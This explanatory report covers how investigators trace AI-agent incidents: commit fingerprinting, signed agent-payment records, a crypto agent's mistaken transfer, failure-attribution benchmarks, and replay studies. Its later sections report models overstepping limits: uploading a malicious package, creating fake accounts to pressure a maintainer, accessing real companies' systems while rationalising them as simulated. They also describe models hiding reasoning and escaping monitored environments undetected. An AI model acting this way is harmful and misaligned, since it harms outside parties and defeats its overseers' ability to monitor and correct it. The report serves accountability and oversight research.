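The 97.2% is an average over the five agents, weighted by their number of pull requests. Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise, which raises the average. If each agent counted equally, the average would be about 89%. Claude Code had an F1 of 67%, with precision of 82% and recall of 57%.

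Agents seem to differ more in how they describe their changes than in the code they write. The most useful measurement for telling them apart was the proportion of commit messages longer than one line, with 44.7% of the total importance. The concentration of changes in a few files came next, with 10.1%. The content of the code mattered less, and in Ghaleb's second study, four ways of representing the code all did poorly.

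The strongest clue in the first study, multi-line commit messages, came partly from co-author tags, which take up a line of their own. Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), removed the tags before measuring anything, and the share of multi-line messages fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin.

In the first study, Ghaleb had concluded that Codex writes unusually detailed messages, because message length was so important for recognising it. The follow-up also corrected this: length helps identify Codex because its messages are unusually short, with a median of 35 characters.

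The 97.2% doesn't measure how well the program could find agent code among human code, because all 33,580 pull requests came from agents. If Tom from the online shop had submitted one he had written himself, the program would have had to attribute it to one of the five agents. AIDev could also label these pull requests only because the agents were identifiable in some other way. Someone who removes the tag may well also edit the code and rewrite the description, which contains most of the signal. The paper concludes that fingerprints make it possible to detect agent code that people submit as their own, but leaves testing this to future work.

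#### Unknown agents and missing tags

*AgenTag* addresses some of these objections. Ghaleb removed tags, links, standard templates and the tools' names. Using only the text of pull requests and commits, the program achieved a weighted F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.973 when it could read everything. The score for Codex hardly changed, but Claude Code's fell from 0.717 to 0.446, making it the hardest of the five agents to recognise without its tag. Claude Code is also the agent that most often works under a programmer's own name.

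To simulate a new agent, Ghaleb trained the program on four agents at a time and tested whether it could flag the fifth agent's pull requests as unfamiliar. The average AUC, which is the probability that the program scores a random pull request from the unknown agent as less familiar than one from a known agent, was 0.837. Guessing would give 0.5. Devin was the easiest to spot, at 0.906, while Codex, Copilot and Claude Code were all around 0.80. With ten labelled examples of the new agent, the program could start to identify it by name, but its F1 for that agent was only 0.551.

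Ghaleb writes that the result "supports triage rather than adjudication", meaning that it can help decide which pull requests to examine but not who wrote them. It may be less useful to an investigator than that suggests, because the test compared unknown agents with known ones and did not consider whether a person had written an unfamiliar pull request.

In a separate test comparing agents with people, the program reached an F1 of 0.89 with all its evidence, and 0.81 using text alone on repositories it had not seen in training. Ghaleb then read the 40 pull requests labeled human that the program rated most likely to be an agent's. Fourteen disclosed AI help, sixteen had the structured style typical of agents, and ten were inconclusive.

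### When most commits are human

Ghaleb tested the program on equal numbers of human and agent pull requests. In most projects agents are a small minority, so a positive result is less likely to be correct than it was in the test. If a detector is right about 89% of both agent and human commits, and 59 of every 1,000 commits are an agent's, it will flag about 53 of the agent commits and about 104 of the 941 human ones. About two thirds of the commits it flags will therefore be human.

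Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures, and tested several detectors on repositories not used to train them. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859. At the share of agent commits they observed, 5.9%, its precision was at most 0.332. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, ranked a smaller sample about as well as the purpose-built detectors.

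The true precision may be somewhat higher, because Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been untagged agent commits, though nobody can tell how many.

Their detectors relied mostly on message length and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the typical human one. A user can erase that difference by telling the agent to keep its messages short. Such differences can also shrink by accident. Copilot's commits came to follow a standard squash-merge template less often, and the AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, one detector's AUC for it was 0.524, barely above chance, and another's was 0.702.

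### Populations and single cases

Across a whole population of code, tags give a useful minimum for the share of commits made by agents. If a share *q* of all commits has an AI trace, and agents leave a trace on a share *r* of their commits, the true share is about *q*/*r*, ignoring false tags. With the census's 6.7% for March 2026 as *q*, the true share would be 13% if agents left a trace on half their commits and 67% if they left one on a tenth. Nobody has a good value for *r*. It differs between tools and can change suddenly with a new default setting, so a rise in tagged commits may partly reflect more frequent tagging.

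Comparisons between human and agent code are less reliable. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) studied AI-written code in 6,699 repositories but included only commits with explicit traces of AI use, so its results describe programmers who leave the tags on. These programmers may be more careful than those who remove the tags, or may only be less concerned about others knowing they used AI.

To examine whether agents cause more bugs, Khosravani and Mockus looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. This suggests agents don't cause more bugs, but Khosravani and Mockus call it some of their weakest evidence, partly because between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing from the archive. Their human group would also include commits by agents that left no trace.

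In a single case, a bot account or a tag on the original commit is good evidence that an agent took part, though it doesn't show that the agent wrote the faulty line. The lack of a tag is poor evidence that a person wrote it. The Radar's individual entries are therefore more useful to an investigator than its total. Each entry leads to a particular commit that anyone can open, and readers can correct a wrong entry, as Wiz's readers corrected Wiz.

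A fingerprint is much weaker evidence. If only one in three of a detector's flags is correct, someone accused on the basis of a flag alone would more likely than not be innocent. The detector could help a company decide which of 5,000 commits to ask its engineers about first.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how hard it may be to tell from code alone whether an agent wrote it. A contributor proposed a change to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. No commit had an agent's signature. The maintainer closed the pull request with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said that AI tools had only helped with autocompletion. A detector might well have flagged the code as AI-generated too, since it would have analyzed the same unusually large change.

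## Payments and ledgers: what a transaction labelled as an agent's proves

Every card payment leaves records at the merchant, the card network and the bank that issued the card, whereas a programmer can leave an agent's name off a commit. The payment records normally show the card used, the amount, the merchant and the time. If the cardholder disputes the charge, the bank mostly needs to know whether the cardholder or a thief made the payment.

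A cardholder may have asked an agent to buy something and still not have wanted what it bought. The merchant can reply that it filled a valid order, and the bank may see nothing unusual. Mastercard says merchants cannot easily tell whether an agent is legitimate or a malicious bot, whether the customer authorised the purchase, or whether the agent followed instructions. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what the customer authorised.

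### What agents and customers sign

Visa, Mastercard and Google have each designed a scheme to supply some of this information. The schemes use digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, and it stops matching if anybody changes the signed data.

In Visa's scheme, the agent signs the request it sends to a merchant's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant uses the agent's public key to check that the request is authentic and unaltered. Websites used to recognise agents by network address and by the name a program gives itself, but *Securing agentic commerce*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, points out that both are easy to fake. Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on signed requests that also carry a timestamp and cannot be reused.

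According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a request under Visa's protocol shows that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy something, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, how the customer will pay. None of this records what the customer asked for. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* adds that the agent signs the customer and payment data with the same key as the request itself. The signatures can therefore show which agent made the request, but they don't independently prove that the customer agreed to it.

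Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on signed requests. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it links the customer's identity, the instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record that all parties can consult in a dispute. How much the record helps depends on whether the "instructions" are the customer's own words or only limits somebody derived from them.

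Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). An alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a starting point for new specifications. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees the two as complementary, with AP2 defining how a customer gives consent and Verifiable Intent preserving that consent as evidence.

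### A disputed pair of sneakers

AP2 stores the customer's limits in signed records called mandates. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers what it may pay and goes to the companies that process the payment. If the customer is present, they approve the finished order. If not, they approve "open" mandates containing limits, which the agent later "closes" by applying them to a particular order.

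AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of gold sneakers that an agent buys for $199. Suppose the seller is the online shop, and a customer called Dana has told her agent to get her the gold SuperShoes if they cost less than $200. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They name one product, one shop and a maximum of $200, and they expire after an hour.
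2. A screen that no AI model controls shows Dana the drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
3. The agent puts together an order and the shop signs it: one pair, women's size 9, $199, with returns accepted for 30 days.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so another agent cannot use them.
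5. The company that stores Dana's card details checks the payment against her limits, and the shop checks the order. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

The records give precise times. In the sample data, the agent signed the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open one was created. The OpenAI transcripts had no times for individual actions.

When the shoes arrive, Dana disputes the charge. How far the records help depends on her complaint.

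| Dana's complaint | What the signed records show | Does this settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent more than she allowed | A limit of $200 and a price of $199 | Yes |
| The agent used a shop she had not approved | The shop's name in the open mandate | Yes |
| The shop changed the order afterwards | The order that the shop signed | Yes |
| She never approved anything | A signature, either with her own key or by the agent's provider | Partly |
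| The shoes are size 9 and she wears size 8 | A product code that includes size 9 | As regards the shop, but not the agent |
| A dishonest advertisement misled the agent | Nothing about why the agent chose the product | No |
| The shoes never arrived | An order number, but no proof of delivery | No |

The complaint about the size could easily arise from the sample data. The open mandate titles the product "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and only the product code includes the size. The full title, with "Women's 9", first appears in the order that the shop signs after Dana has left. If her approval screen showed only the shorter title, she could have approved the wrong size without seeing it.

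The shop would have a strong defence, because it sent exactly the product in the mandate. Dana's case against the agent's provider would depend on whether she had told the agent her size, and the mandates have no field for that. With 30 days to return the shoes, she probably wouldn't bother to argue. A mistake over a plane ticket could cost her more. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that stays within every signed limit but buys a $380 flight to Denver International when the customer meant a regional airport.

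#### The agent writes what the customer signs

AP2's FAQ presents the signed mandate as protection against an agent that "hallucinates" and buys the wrong thing. This works if the agent makes its mistake after Dana has signed, because the shop or the card company can reject an order that breaks her limits. But the agent also drafts the mandates. If it misunderstood her before she signed, the mistake is in the mandate she signs, and her signature makes it look like her own decision.

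The agent has to restate Dana's request as it understood it, which gives her a chance to notice a mistake. In version 0.1 of AP2, a mandate could preserve this restatement in a field called "Prompt Playback". The fields listed for version 0.2 do not include it, and neither version's list includes the customer's own words. The session log is therefore still an investigator's only record of what Dana asked for. Privacy may be one reason for these omissions, since the protocol aims to keep people's conversations with their agents confidential.

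Some requests are also hard to turn into limits. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to express as a limit, but the current version of AP2 has no type of limit for "near the main stage". The agent could list acceptable tickets one by one, developers could define a new type of limit, or an unsure merchant could ask the customer to come back and confirm.

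#### Whose signature it is

Dana may not have signed anything herself, because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, she has a digital credential from a party outside the agent, and her approval produces a signature with her key. In the other, the agent's provider obtains her consent and signs with its own key. The sample open mandates use the second arrangement, with a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

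If Dana denies approving the purchase, the second kind of signature is much weaker evidence. It shows only that the provider's system recorded her consent, and the provider is the company whose agent she is complaining about. The protocol requires the provider to keep its key out of the agent's reach, but an investigator would have to examine the provider's systems to check whether it did.

The signatures also don't help explain why the agent chose a product. If a malicious product page tricked Dana's agent into buying the sneakers, the mandates and receipts would look the same as for an honest purchase. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and sets limits to cap the damage.

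#### Finding the records later

The shop and the agent hold the checkout mandate, while the agent and the payment companies hold the payment mandate. Both contain the same hash of the order, a short code calculated from its contents, so an investigator who has both mandates can match them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how to verify the records in a dispute but leaves open how long anyone must keep them, how a bank would retrieve them and how to decide the dispute.

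The shop's copy may be incomplete too, because the agent has to hide whatever the shop does not need to see. If Dana had also accepted a blue pair, the shop's copy of the open mandate would not show that. Her bank might then have to ask the agent's provider for the full list of what she approved.

Stone's *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, starts from a similar distinction. Valid signatures prove that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions satisfied the customer's mandate. The draft therefore puts disputes about cryptographic evidence in a separate class.

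### Payments without a label

An agent's purchase may carry no label. Google has a separate feature that buys things directly on a store's website, and an agent that fills in an ordinary checkout page could leave the same card record as its user would. Version 0.1 of AP2 required the payment mandate to include a signal to the card network and the bank that an agent was involved, but in the current documentation the message requesting payment "may" include one. A payment without a label is therefore weak evidence that a person made it, much like a commit without a tag.

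Card payments made by agents may later get a common label. EMVCo, which develops specifications for card payments worldwide, invited comments until September 30, 2026 on a draft framework for agent payments. The draft describes "Intent Services", through which merchants, banks and others could register what a customer had authorised and look it up before, during or after the payment. This might help Dana's bank, but the bank could look up only what somebody had registered. EMVCo says only that it may consider a standard signal for agent transactions in the future. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt Intent Services yet. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International have also begun working on common standards for identifying shopping agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team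 up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

No well-known dispute, fraud case or court ruling seems to have been decided by an agent label. One may have been decided that way privately, since banks and merchants settle many card disputes out of public view. For now, the claim that these records will resolve disputes is based on how the systems are designed.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On a public blockchain, anyone can look up the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time of a cryptocurrency payment. But the addresses do not include their owners' names, and the blockchain does not record why somebody sent the money or whether the sender was a person or a program.

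In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency worth several hundred thousand dollars. Its developer, Nik Pash, had built it with OpenClaw, the program used in the matplotlib attack, and given it a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When someone asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320 in total) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent more than 52 million of its tokens.

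Nobody seems to dispute the transfer, but estimates of its value vary. The developer put it at about $450,000. The agent wrote, in a post quoted by ForkLog, that it had meant to send four dollars and had given away "a quarter million". People have offered at least three explanations.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, writing as pashpashpash, blames the agent's loss of memory. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and went back to giving tokens to people who begged online, but no longer knew about the tokens it already had. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

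ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, also describes a suspected decimal error, in which the agent sent 52,439,283 tokens instead of 52,439. A third possibility is a publicity stunt. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* reports that traders wondered whether it was one as the token became popular, with about $42 million in trades within 24 hours. The agent's wallet received fees from those trades, and its balance rose above $300,000.

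Blockchain records can help distinguish a decimal error from the mistake Pash describes. If Pash is right, the public record should show that the agent bought a small number of tokens shortly before the transfer and then sent its exact balance. The agent wrote that it had sent its "entire holdings". If that is right, a decimal error could have matched the exact balance only by coincidence. The smaller figure may be just the larger one divided by a thousand. But someone planning a stunt could also have sent the whole balance, and anyone with the wallet's key could have made the transfer by hand.

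The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), another AI-written entry in the incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misread request. But according to the developer, the agent understood the request and misread its own balance.

Session logs could settle much of this. OpenClaw saves each conversation to a file, and Pash writes that the agent read the old ones. But Pash published only one part of the logs, the error message from the crash, which helps explain why the old session stopped but not why the new one sent the tokens. The public explanation therefore relies on the developer's account, though the developer may well have consulted the logs when writing it.

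Pash's account is also incomplete. According to Pash, the agent lost its knowledge of its balance when the session in which it had checked the balance crashed. But if the agent could read that session's transcripts, it could presumably have found those checks. The new session's transcript should show whether the agent read that far and what balance it saw just before it sent the tokens.

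## Experiments on finding the cause in a complete record

If Nik Pash published the full transcript of the session in which Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away, readers would still have to decide where the session went wrong. The transfer was the last step, and the mistake that led to it may have come much earlier. Researchers call finding that mistake *failure attribution*. They have tested people and language models on complete logs, and both find it hard.

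### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by systems in which several agents take turns. For example, one agent might plan, another browse the web and a third read files. The systems had failed to answer research questions, so the failures harmed no one.

A program taking the test has to find the *decisive error*. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistake at step *t* with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones to fit. Call the result τ′. The mistake was decisive if

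*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest one counts.

Suppose the online shop had used three agents. The first put the live database's address into the plan at step 3, the second wrote a script with that address at step 7, and the third ran the script at step 12. The decisive error is at step 3, although the third agent deleted the table. Placing the error there suits an engineer who wants to repair the system. A court might care more about step 12, where a request for confirmation could still have saved the data.

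The definition is also somewhat unclear about how much the later steps may change. If they may all become correct, fixing even a harmless slip at step 1 would rescue the run, so the slip would count as decisive.

Three experts worked out the benchmark's answers by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their first judgments, and they discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed. They did not correct a step and run the system again, so the answers are expert opinions about what would have happened if a step had been corrected.

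Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the errors in three ways. These are averages over the benchmark's two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choose the half with the mistake, then halve again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
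| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% results come from two different methods, though the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". The method that was best at naming the agent found the right step less often than guessing did. Guessing does fairly well because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently do better.

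Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may also act many times in one run, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the shop's case, a program could blame the first agent for something harmless at step 9 and still be marked correct on the agent. The score for naming agents therefore overstates how well a program has understood the failures.

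### Newer models and harder questions

Results have improved only slightly since then. *DeFA* (October 2026) tested the step-by-step method on Who&When with three models. The models found the exact step in 22 to 27% of runs and the responsible agent in 41 to 47%. In about 60% of runs, they came within three steps. Part of the gain over 14.2% comes from a difference in averaging. Zhang and colleagues gave the two kinds of system equal weight, while *DeFA* counts every run once, and most runs come from the systems with short logs.

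A program that gets within three steps of the cause may be good enough for an investigator, who can read seven steps in a few minutes. But a program that is wrong about the exact step three times out of four can't replace the investigator.

One reason for the errors is that an early mistake makes everything after it look bad. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". The shop's deletion at step 12 looks far more alarming than a wrong address at step 3, so a program that scores each step separately tends to choose step 12. The paper's method estimates which earlier steps each later one depended on and shifts suspicion back to those steps. It outperforms the methods the paper compares it with.

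In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations that a language model forms of each step as it reads a log. The decisive steps barely stood out there either, and the researchers had to train a separate program to bring out the difference. This may be because whether a mistake was decisive depends on what the other agents did with it.

Some failures may not have a single right answer. *DeFA* also uses a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, which accepts several answers for some of its runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores the explanations that models give, using GPT-5.1 to compare each one with the human annotators' explanation and mark it out of ten. Two other judge models ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so the results depend little on the choice of judge. The scores still rely on the annotators having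 identified the cause correctly.

Harm may be easier to trace than a wrong answer in one respect, because anybody reading the transcript of a deletion can see which command did the damage. The benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model can find what led the agent to run that command, and models that read logs still do poorly at this.

### Replaying a run

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that investigators can run on a language model. In resampling, they cut off the transcript just before the action they are studying, change one thing, and let the model continue. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. Investigators therefore have to run both the changed and the unchanged versions many times and compare how often the harmful action occurs.

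In a hypothetical test, the shop's investigator restarts the original agent just before it wrote the cleanup script, with a copy of the database in place of the real one. The agent deletes the customer table in 30 of 100 unchanged replays, and in 6 of another 100 after the investigator adds the words "live database" next to the address in the settings file. The difference is 24 percentage points, give or take about 10, so the missing label very probably mattered. If the rates are exact, the label would have prevented at least 80% of the deletions that happened without it.

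Replaying the labelled version only once would have given the investigator almost no evidence. The table would probably have survived, but it would have survived 70% of the time without the label as well.

Replays can also identify more than one cause. If taking away the password's permission to delete brings the rate to zero, then the permission and the missing label both contributed, and the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

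Runs of the same test can have different outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single rerun would look harmless 79% of the time, and five reruns would all look harmless 31% of the time.

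### Anthropic's revised explanation

The most detailed public use of replays so far concerns the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic based its explanation of them largely on the models' written reasoning, in which the models had treated real systems as part of the simulation their prompts described. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment* (a model acting as its developers intend).

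In September the company wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had replayed edited versions of the transcripts, stopped copies of the runs at many points to question the models, and examined the models' internal activity. They now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

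The replays tested what each model had been responding to:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that a host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Internal research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | It backed off in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
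| Internal research model | Reasoning that began with a statement that the situation was real | It backed off in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, and almost always only to read data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

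#### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

The researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading its malicious package to PyPI. When they added signs of a real network, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as without those signs.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of the July explanation. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. But the belief still mattered, because the model gave up its original route to PyPI when a message stated plainly that the network was real. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. The model seems to have been willing to go ahead unless it was certain that the target was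 real, which fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised evidence of a real system in about 1% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers directly asked only the copies. But the original model described the result as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, so a failure to comment does not fully explain the difference.

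The model's stated belief about whether its actions might affect real systems depended on when the researchers asked, so an investigator who asked only once could have got almost any answer. Soon after the model had settled on the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, near action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after the session's second context compaction, the summarising step suspected in the OpenClaw inbox case.

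The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% for ordinary questions).

Anthropic has tools that describe a model's internal states in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's description suggested that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The same tool sometimes described the model's answers to questions as rationalisation. But those answers were arguments for carrying on, so the tool may only have been summarising the text.

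#### The model that stopped

In July Anthropic had singled out its internal research model for the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see. After breaking into a real company's systems, the model recognised the company's name and stopped unprompted. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better to such situations.

When the researchers replayed the run from that point for up to ten more actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck. The model might still have stopped eventually if each decision to continue is fairly independent of the last, but Anthropic does not know whether that is so. Readers could not have learned this from the original transcript, because it records only one outcome.

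The model had also spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It judged that 31% of the evidence suggested it was, whereas a separate copy judged that 66% did. In replays of this period, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. But when the instructions offered an approved way to give up, it used that option in every replay within four turns of losing its assigned target. The lack of such an option therefore seems to have been one of the causes, and test designers can fix it.

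#### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised its target as a real company, so it did not attack because it thought it was in a simulation. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. The replays support this account, since evidence that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour far more than further evidence that the company was real, which had hardly any effect.

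Opus 4.7's answers about permission depended on the question. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, it admitted every time that it had none. An investigator who asked only the second question might have read the reply as a confession that the model had known it was trespassing. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases had also explained themselves only after somebody questioned them.

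#### What the replays could not settle

An edited transcript may look unnatural to the model, and in longer replays another Claude model had to invent the results of the tool calls. Since the researchers did not restart the runs from the beginning, the model's own earlier misconduct also remained in its context, which seems to have affected its behavior. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before a harmful step, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step.

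Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. It warns that comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, and a single rate can depend on how it is measured. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it went ahead in about 45% of replays when measured over several turns, and about 77% when measured over only the next turn.

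Researchers have the most experience interpreting the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than replays or internal activity. This is a little surprising, because the report criticises its predecessor for believing what the models wrote. Written reasoning and answers are useful only if a model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Replays require neither assumption, and they produced the report's strongest findings. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

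The company was also investigating its own products, though outsiders can check part of its account against the published PyPI transcript. AISI separately investigated the worst of its own runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project in that run and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

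### Causes outside the transcript

Investigators can also replay the same transcript with a different model. Anthropic gave other Claude models the PyPI transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Mythos 5 declined to continue in about 23% of replays. Most of the others declined in 53 to 67%, and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, declined every time. The situation was the same for all of them, so something about Mythos 5 must have contributed. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this points to a system factor as well as a contextual one.

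Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained two, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a goal was out of reach. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained version of the model a broader set of these tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst.

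Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript, even a complete one. An outside investigator would need the developer to share its training records and run the experiment. The shop could replay its own agent's session if the provider still offered the same version of the model, but it could not retrain the model to test a theory about its training.

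### How much reasoning appears in the log

Mythos 5 wrote a great deal of reasoning that was a poor guide to its actions. A different problem arises when a model does not write its reasoning down. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

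One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems estimated to take about 6 minutes at most.

Choosing between a live database and a test copy takes far less thought than that. A current model could presumably do it without writing anything down, and the shop's investigator would find a deletion with no reasoning before it. But the test measured only what models can do without visible reasoning, so it doesn't show how often agents at work leave out the consideration that decided their action.

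AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Here too, the models were following an instruction, and the report has no figures for how often they leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

#### Reasons to keep the reasoning anyway

A log of actions alone is not a safe substitute for a record that includes the model's reasoning. In another of AISI's tests, models tried to escape from simulated environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version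 without its usual safeguards. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. An investigator with only a list of tool calls would face much the same difficulty as that monitor.

Accountability is also part of the argument. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as one of the main purposes of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that progress in AI should not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

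Written reasoning can be useful evidence even when its conclusion is wrong. Shortly before Mythos 5 began trying to get an account on PyPI, it wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be a real attack and "not okay". It then persuaded itself that the site was simulated. That conclusion is little evidence of its motives, but the passage shows that the danger had come up in the run more than a thousand actions before the package went online, which the tool calls alone would not have shown. A person or program reading along could have stopped the run at that point.

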